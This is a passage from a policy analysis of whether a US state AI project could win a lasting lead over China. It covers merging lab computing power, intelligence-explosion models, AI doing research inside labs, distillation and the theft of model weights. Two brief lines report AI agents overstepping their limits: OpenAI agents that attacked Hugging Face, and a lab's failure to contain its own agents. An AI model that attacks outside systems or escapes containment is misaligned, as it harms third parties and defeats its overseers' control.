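| Every AI chip owned by the five largest American data-centre companies | 8 times | 16 months |

The second row assumes that each laboratory, like OpenAI in 2025, uses about half its computing power to answer customers' requests. A project that stopped serving customers could double its computing power for research but would lose the revenue. The third row keeps this assumption and adds a figure from another source. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Taking all of these companies' computing power would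 shut down cloud services that much of the economy uses, so 16 months is an upper limit for anything short of a wartime mobilisation.

China has less to combine. Its companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is less than OpenAI alone uses. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The conversion into months depends on the growth rate. Longer training runs account for about a third of past growth, according to Epoch AI, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If companies reach that limit around 2027 and growth slows from 5 times to about 3.6 times a year, the same fourfold gain would equal 13 months of growth instead of 10.

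Private firms could also combine some of their computing power themselves. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding chips faster than the industry as a whole. If one company held half the usable chips, a state merger would only double its computing power and gain about five months.

A project also can't use combined chips at full efficiency straight away. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's. Berg and Ho also point out that developers test their methods on a series of smaller runs before a very large one, and the smaller runs take time however many chips are available. Extra computing power might still bring progress forward by more than these estimates if AI could do much of the research itself.

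### What else a government could bring

Governments can clear obstacles that companies cannot. Aschenbrenner calls American limits on power for data centres "entirely self-made" and blames climate commitments, slow permits and environmental reviews. Berg and Ho report that power plants larger than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, while companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two, according to Epoch AI's dashboard. A government that got the power ready in two years would remove much of the wait for electricity.

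It could do this without merging the laboratories. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) is an executive order on permits for privately owned sites. Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked the Act for oil in October 2026. Mondaq's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under The Defense Production Act (Trump EO Tracker)* reports that another order gave the energy and interior secretaries their own powers under the Act over energy production and construction. An analyst should therefore count faster access to power as a benefit of a state project only if the government would not have provided it to private firms.

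Government involvement can also slow construction. An August 2026 executive order lets the Department of Energy block or restrict foreign-made grid equipment on security grounds. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) warns that large data-centre projects may face closer scrutiny as a result.

If the state compelled firms to cooperate, the project could combine their methods as well as their chips. Each firm has probably found training techniques that the others lack, and a shared team could use the best of them. Combining methods might help as much as combining chips, but outsiders cannot measure the gain because the firms keep their methods secret.

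Classified data is also hard to value. Intelligence archives and weapons-test records would probably add little to a model's general ability, since models already learn from an enormous amount of text and code. Such data would be more useful later, when the project tried to turn its AI into military equipment.

### What a merger would cost

The nine months gained by combining the laboratories' chips does not account for delays in setting up the project. If negotiations, security clearances and moving people to new sites held up research for six months, only three months of the gain would remain. Government purchasing rules could add further delay if they applied to every chip order. A project could avoid some of these delays by leaving teams where they are and using the firms' existing contracts, but it would then be harder to guard.

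The government can order a company to supply computing power, but it cannot force researchers to stay. Some would object to military work, and many foreign researchers might fail to get a security clearance. Losing a tenth of the staff could do great harm if they were the ones who knew how to manage the largest training runs, and little harm otherwise.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) adds that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic than several competing ones and might innovate less. It reaches no firm view on whether the benefit of combining their chips would outweigh these drawbacks.

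Whether a merger helps depends partly on how long the race lasts. Suppose better methods triple what developers get from each chip every year while firms compete, but only double it inside a single project. The merged project would then lose ground by a factor of 1.5 each year, which would offset its 3.5-fold advantage in chips after about three years. The case for a merger is therefore strongest if the decisive period is short, as Aschenbrenner expects. If AGI is still ten years away, competing firms would probably reach it sooner than a merged project.

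Lost sales would be the largest financial cost. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026, up from $9 billion three months earlier, and a state that kept the best models to itself would give up much of this income. The companies would still have to pay for computing. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it cannot cancel comes to about $41 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. If the government had to cover both, it would be spending about three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP before buying any new chips.

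## Testing whether the project would set off an intelligence explosion

Merging the leading companies' chips would give a state project a one-time lead of several months. A lead large enough to disarm a nuclear power would probably also require an intelligence explosion. The explosion would probably come from better software for training and running AI, which would let the same chips run more or smarter AI systems as researchers, and these would then improve the software further.

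The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that they would not necessarily do so, because the growing difficulty of research can outweigh the help from AI.

### How the loop works

Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research group, describe the loop with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time developers double their total research to date. Software efficiency is how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of computing power.

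The model assumes that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Three steps then give the speed of the loop:

1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it.
2. Each doubling also lets the same chips do research twice as fast.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

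At r = 1 the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty, so progress continues at a constant rate. The table shows ten doublings, assuming the first takes three months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 14 months | 74 months |
| 1 | The same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 1 month | 19 months |
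| 2 | 29% shorter | 4 days | 10 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At r = 2, a project would therefore match more than seven years of past progress in ten months. At r = 0.8, the same progress would take over six years, hardly faster than past progress without an intelligence explosion, even though the first doubling took only three months.

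A government can shorten the first doubling by supplying more chips. If the project did twice as much research each month, all the times in the table would halve, to 37 months at r = 0.8 and about nine months at r = 1.2. But spending more would not raise r, which depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find. Seven times the chips would also probably produce less than seven times the research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

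The model cannot hold forever. At r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that the equations give infinite progress after about 27 months, which is impossible. Software must approach some limit, and r must then fall below 1. The important question for a state project is how many doublings happen before that point.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in research effort with the improvement in software that followed. Ho and Whitfill (2025) did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Much of the probability lay above r = 1, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. They also found serious problems with the data on effort and results.

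Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume efficiency triples each year. They assume research effort also triples, because staff numbers and computing power for experiments have each grown at about that rate. This gives r = 1, which is the threshold.

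Other estimates of efficiency growth lead to very different answers. The table uses figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, along with their assumption that effort triples each year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, their central figure | 3 times | 1.0 |
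| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

An analyst could choose a row that implies an intelligence explosion is impossible, or one that implies it would take less than a year. The published data do not justify confidence in either conclusion. They also come from a period when people did most of the research. AI systems doing the research might find improvements that people would have missed, or run out of improvements sooner.

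### Whether experiments would hold AI back

The main objection to the model is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. A million AI researchers would be little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on the final training of its models and the other 90% on experiments.

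The size of the problem depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers, with no more experiments, multiplies research output by only the square root of two, a 41% increase. At r = 1.2, each doubling would then take 26% longer than the last, instead of 11% less time, and ten doublings would take about 105 months instead of 19. The loop would accelerate only if r were above 2.

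Davidson and his co-authors reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If developers can train a given model with half the computing power, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that size. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, and the original calculation still holds. AI might also choose more informative experiments.

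This reply works only if small experiments show what will help large models. Some methods barely help small models but greatly improve the largest ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which software improvements help only until they match the available computing power. If computing power is at 100, raising software from 10 to 100 makes AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the project gets more chips.

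Past data have not settled the question, because the numbers of researchers and chips have grown together. One attempt to separate their effects used changes in relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as inconclusive. In a July 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, two of them wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

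If experiments are the bottleneck, a state project's extra chips become more valuable, but the feedback loop becomes weaker. The project might then beat its rivals by several months by having more computing power, without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Revenue could also drive the loop, because better AI earns more money to spend on chips. This is slower than improving software, since it requires building chips and data centres. A project that kept its best models to itself would also lose this part of the loop.

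### Other ways the loop could stall

AI may speed up some parts of research and not others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total computation. If AI reduced one process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop until AI could improve the other process too.

Some kinds of software also have little room left to improve. A program that already uses a chip at half its top speed can at most become twice as fast. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The agents can make the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit, but this may be weak evidence of how well they will do on the harder ones.

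A shortage of good training data could slow progress in a similar way. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This is harder for work whose results take months to appear.

For a state that wants to disarm its rivals, the most important possibility is a narrow intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. The state could end up with AI that is superb at programming and mathematics but only modestly helpful in developing underwater sensors or interceptors. Advances might later spread to other fields, for example if AI invented a way to learn from very few examples. But an analyst should not assume that AI far better than people at improving AI will be equally good at military engineering.

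### Evidence from inside the laboratories

AI now does a substantial part of the work at the leading American AI companies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, includes an index of the company's own research. Its model Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

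Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, and there is no standard method that would let outsiders compare laboratories.

Claude's 26% share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, if people spend a lot of time checking the results.

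OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defined this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The system is evidence of AI doing research, but it does not meet the Forethought model's assumption that AI does all of it.

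OpenAI's researchers are using AI more. A chart from the company's report, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures measure what the company puts into research, so they show that it values the agents but not how much faster it makes progress.

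Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Anthropic staff surveyed for the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April reported being about four times as productive with AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this figure and offers a best guess, with low confidence, that AI made employees' work about 1.55 times as fast. METR (2026) similarly doubted a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because the sample was small and people have difficulty judging such effects.

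Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. But a programmer with an AI assistant can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. Better evidence comes from a test of judgement, in which Anthropic compared its models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This result is relevant to the common argument that AI can carry out research but lacks the taste to direct it.

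### How fast research is actually moving

The overall pace of research matters more than the speedup on any one task. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This does not contradict the August report, because Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, while METR compared it with the year before, when the company had fewer chips. AI may therefore account for only part of the speedup METR found.

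METR's finding is still the strongest public sign of acceleration, because its researchers saw internal data and interviewed staff. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, and that the pace could increase further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations.

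Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop could already sustain itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. At r = 1, progress would accelerate without more people or chips only if those points also roughly doubled research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

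They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. If the older model gave no productivity gain and the newer one gave the fourfold gain that staff reported, productivity would have grown by about 9% per point, well below the threshold. They think the fourfold figure is too high. Using Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 instead would give less than 3% per point.

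The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but the margin is uncertain. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point. The fourfold gain, if real, would exceed that at 9% per point. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and if nearly all of the gain came in the last eight, the recent figure would be about 17%. But making researchers more productive raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, because experiments still need chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and expect the effect of each point to grow.

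Informed forecasts also differ. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert saw a 20% chance, and the median expert forecaster an 8% chance, that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029. Both forecasts predate the evidence from 2026. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In September, Clark published a joint paper with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and others. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper tentatively extrapolates that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Its authors include both people who run leading laboratories and people who have long warned about them, so the concern is not just company publicity. But extending a trend in the length of tasks does not show that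 r is above 1.

Developers may also choose to slow the loop down. Bloomberg's Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. A state project racing a rival might be less willing to pause, although Aschenbrenner hopes a single project with a lead would be more willing.

### Signs that the loop had closed

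The clearest sign of an intelligence explosion would be software improving faster and faster while the numbers of people and chips stayed constant. Laboratories almost never hold both constant, so an assessor has to combine less direct measurements.

| Measurement | Sign of a self-sustaining loop | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in software efficiency | Each doubling takes less time than the last, after allowing for extra staff and chips | Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training |
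| Research gained from each better model | About 15% more research effort per point of capability, if r = 1 | Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them |
| Share of research that AI does alone | AI chooses, tests and applies important improvements without help | AI might do many easy tasks and none of the ones that matter |
| Value of experiments | Extra AI researchers speed up progress even without extra chips for experiments | A result from small models may not hold for large ones |

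Laboratories could measure the value of experiments directly by giving different teams random amounts of AI labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive, so they suggest asking managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. They also want companies to publish how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI agents. There are no public data on the share spent on running the agents.

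The laboratories have also begun to publish pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). OpenAI released its record in November 2026, and Anthropic followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). If loss fell faster without larger training runs, that would suggest faster software progress. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so progress there could accelerate without changing the loss curve.

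An outsider could miss the turning point even with good data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. AI development can cross the threshold before anyone sees it accelerate, and it can also be very fast without crossing it. In the Forethought model, three doublings take nine months at r = 1 and eight months at r = 1.2. An outsider would struggle to distinguish that one-month difference from the ordinary variation between product releases, but by the tenth doubling the difference would be 11 months.

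There may also be no single event to watch for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that can design and develop its successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened. METR's review of the February risk report warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it. A government that waited for full automation might react too late.

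Commercial secrecy adds to the difficulty. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's November assessment, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. A state project would have even stronger reasons to hide such details, and it would not have to release products that revealed its progress. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". Rivals can photograph new data centres and estimate their electricity use, but an intelligence explosion in software could happen on chips the project already had.

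## Estimating how long one country could keep the lead to itself

The best American AI models are about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. A state that hoped to disarm a nuclear power would need its lead to last while factories built what the AI had designed, which could take years. It would have to start further ahead than American companies are today, or keep its rivals from following so closely.

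### How far behind China is

Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, whose owners keep the files private, gives a shorter figure of four months. The best open models are Chinese, but the comparison leaves out closed Chinese models and unreleased models from laboratories in either country.

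The same comparison put the gap at 8 points on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress rather than four. The two figures probably differ because companies release models at irregular intervals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can measure the lag from the US model scoring just above the Chinese one, from the US model scoring just below it, or between smooth trend lines. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 more than eight months earlier. Trend lines are the least affected by the timing of individual releases.

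The gap also varies by task. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on hacking tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short problems, but almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI cautioned that these results did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two American models had made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

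Developers' own scores tend to overstate how good their models are. DeepSeek's results placed its V4 Pro model about two months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a gap of eight months using tests that DeepSeek had not chosen, including some that were never public. CAISI also found that the gap almost disappeared on easy tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics contest, close to the 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on rewriting software in a different programming language.

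Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused a similar dispute in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, noting that Kimi ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi and found it far behind the leading American models on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

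| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | American and Chinese models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
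| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

All of these estimates use release dates, which probably understate the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though it also notes that some companies hosting Chinese models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lead once unreleased models are counted, and it is more likely too low than too high.

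### What a few months are worth

If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of 2^(L/D).

| Lead | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 128 |

"Capability" here means effective computing power. A factor of 16 means a rival using its current methods would need 16 times as much computing power to match the leader's AI.

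A doubling time of four months is close to the present pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the Capabilities Index, so a frontier that rises by 14 points a year doubles about every 3.9 months. Monthly doubling would require something like an intelligence explosion. A country seven months behind would then trail by seven doublings, or about 32 points, which is as much as the frontier now gains in about 27 months.

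The formula assumes that the rival follows the same path L months later. If the leader alone speeds up, the gap grows much larger. Suppose the leader starts seven months ahead and doubles its capability every month for a year, while the rival keeps doubling every four months. The leader gains 12 doublings and the rival gains three, so the gap reaches almost 11 doublings, or a factor of about 1,700.

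None of these factors measures how much stronger one country's military would be. The United States already has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, but its armed forces are not 16 times as strong. Military tasks also have limits that effective computing power does not. For example, a sensor network that finds a tenth of an enemy's submarines could find at most 10 times as many, not 128 times.

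A more useful question is how long the lead must last. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked a version of this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China, and none of them had a clear answer. For a disarming strike, a rough answer is possible. Suppose the attacker needs 36 months to turn its AI into weapons, and a rival with equally good AI needs 24 months to build countermeasures. If the rival gets that AI seven months after the attacker, it finishes at month 31, five months before the weapons are ready. The attacker would therefore need a lead of more than 12 months, and would have to keep it while others tried to copy or steal its AI.

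### How rivals keep up

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide China's AI capability into what it produces at home and what it gets from the United States. The domestic part comes from Chinese researchers, chips and data. The American part includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and training on American models' outputs. A state project might cut off much of the American part but could do little about the domestic part.

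Two House committees see distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, behind much of China's apparent progress. Distillation is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive part. American companies now spend more than half their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that work, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A distiller can skip most of the failed attempts. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Because DeepSeek used its own model, the experiment doesn't show how much the company has taken from American companies.

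Copying has grown quickly. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that Anthropic had linked DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to more than 16 million interactions through over 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect copying. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting 90–99% less data, though it expects them to find ways around the new safeguards. ChinaTalk points out that customers who use a model to write software can still see the code and the actions the model takes. A Chinese laboratory can run that code to check that it works, then train on it. Congress may add penalties for unauthorised distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it in April, according to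 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026).

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suspects that this is why the leading laboratories are so close in capability, and expects the gaps to widen if governments start treating AI methods as national secrets. Some leaks are crimes, such as a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets for Chinese firms, but most happen through ordinary job moves and conversations. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to The Next Web (2026), so fewer may now carry American methods home. But researchers who stay in China also strengthen its laboratories.

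In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. China's known stock of AI chips is equal to about a million Nvidia H100s, so smuggling on that scale would be a useful addition but would still leave China far behind the United States.

### Whether a laboratory can keep out spies

The most damaging leak would be a theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run the model without repeating the research. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

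Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year for *America's Superintelligence Project*. In earlier work, insiders had told its investigators that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because Chinese spies could see everything it did. Gladstone argues that the Chinese government may know more about OpenAI's progress than the American government does, since American intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies. It concludes that the United States has no lead until it secures its laboratories.

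That conclusion is probably too strong. Gladstone's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claims. If Chinese companies had regular access to stolen weights, they would have little reason to run thousands of accounts to copy answers from the same models, and their own models would probably not be seven months behind. But China's intelligence services may have weights that they don't share with companies, or a theft may have given China an old model. Gladstone also reports that most laboratories have improved their security somewhat since its first investigation.

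RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024) defines five levels of security according to the attackers each level should usually stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state intelligence services |
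| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

A project that threatened China's nuclear deterrent would become one of Chinese intelligence's highest priorities, so the project would need level 5 security. RAND thought reaching this level would take years of investment and help from the government.

No leading laboratory is publicly known to meet it. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its claims about which attackers it could stop excluded states that specifically target the company. OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents in July 2026 is another bad sign, although containing an AI is a different problem from stopping spies. Laboratories have good reasons not to publish their defences, so their security may be better than it looks.

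Gladstone warns that guarding the computers would not be enough. Many leading researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals, and Beijing is known to use family and financial ties to recruit sources, including American citizens. A merger already risks losing staff, and excluding everyone with such ties to China would mean losing more.

Suppose spies have a 20% chance each year of stealing the project's best model. The chance of no theft in three years is 0.8³, or 51%. If the yearly risk is 40%, that chance falls to 22%. An assessor who sees no sign of theft after a year shouldn't lower the estimated risk much, because competent spies would leave no sign of the theft.

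### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The first Manhattan Project had much tighter security than today's AI laboratories, with guarded sites, censored mail and rules that kept most workers from knowing what they were building. Soviet intelligence still had several sources inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb's design at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month before the first test. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, independently passed on similar information. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950.

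The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Stolen designs did not save more time because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

Anyone who steals an AI model can skip most of that work. The model runs as soon as the thief has suitable chips, so a single theft could briefly erase the whole lead. The original owner would then pull ahead again. Unless the thief can improve the stolen model, the frontier will be four times as capable after eight months if capability doubles every four months, and 256 times as capable if it doubles every month. A country with a sixteenth of the computing power would find it hard to run the same research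 programme with the stolen model, so chips matter much as uranium did in the 1940s. A spy who can steal each new version would therefore be far more valuable than one who steals a single copy.

The Soviet case also shows that the leading country can misjudge its lead. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. A president who planned to disarm a rival based on an estimate that bad could find that the rival already had the same AI.

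### What could widen the gap

A state project could end distillation by keeping its best model to itself. ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, of how much this might lengthen the American lead. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with small models, but other researchers have reached similar figures.

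Including the earlier estimate for a merger gives a rough upper figure for a state project's lead. Ending distillation would restore the lead to about 13 months, and merging the five leading American laboratories would add about nine months of computing power, for a total of 22. If the merger delayed research by six months, 16 would remain. China could respond by merging its own laboratories, and a single theft could erase the whole lead. The 13-month figure already includes the American advantage in chips, so adding that advantage again would count the same months twice.

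Export controls protect that advantage, but US policy has been inconsistent since the country began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Chinese laboratories can also rent American chips in other countries, though ChinaTalk expects this access may soon end. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls, immature domestic chips and the action against distillation could together put Chinese models up to nine months behind.

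A lack of capital also contributes to the shortage. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of money. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Looser controls would therefore help China less than the difference in chips suggests, unless its government also provided the money. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", but it competes with the companies they restrict.

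China's own chip production is harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, together they would have provided less than an eighth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that Huawei had relied on silicon wafers from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer, with worse performance. It predicted that China would not catch up in time to matter by 2027. Pimpale thinks a longer race would favour China, because it has more industrial capacity to build chips and power data centres. The American lead in chips is therefore most secure if AGI arrives soon.

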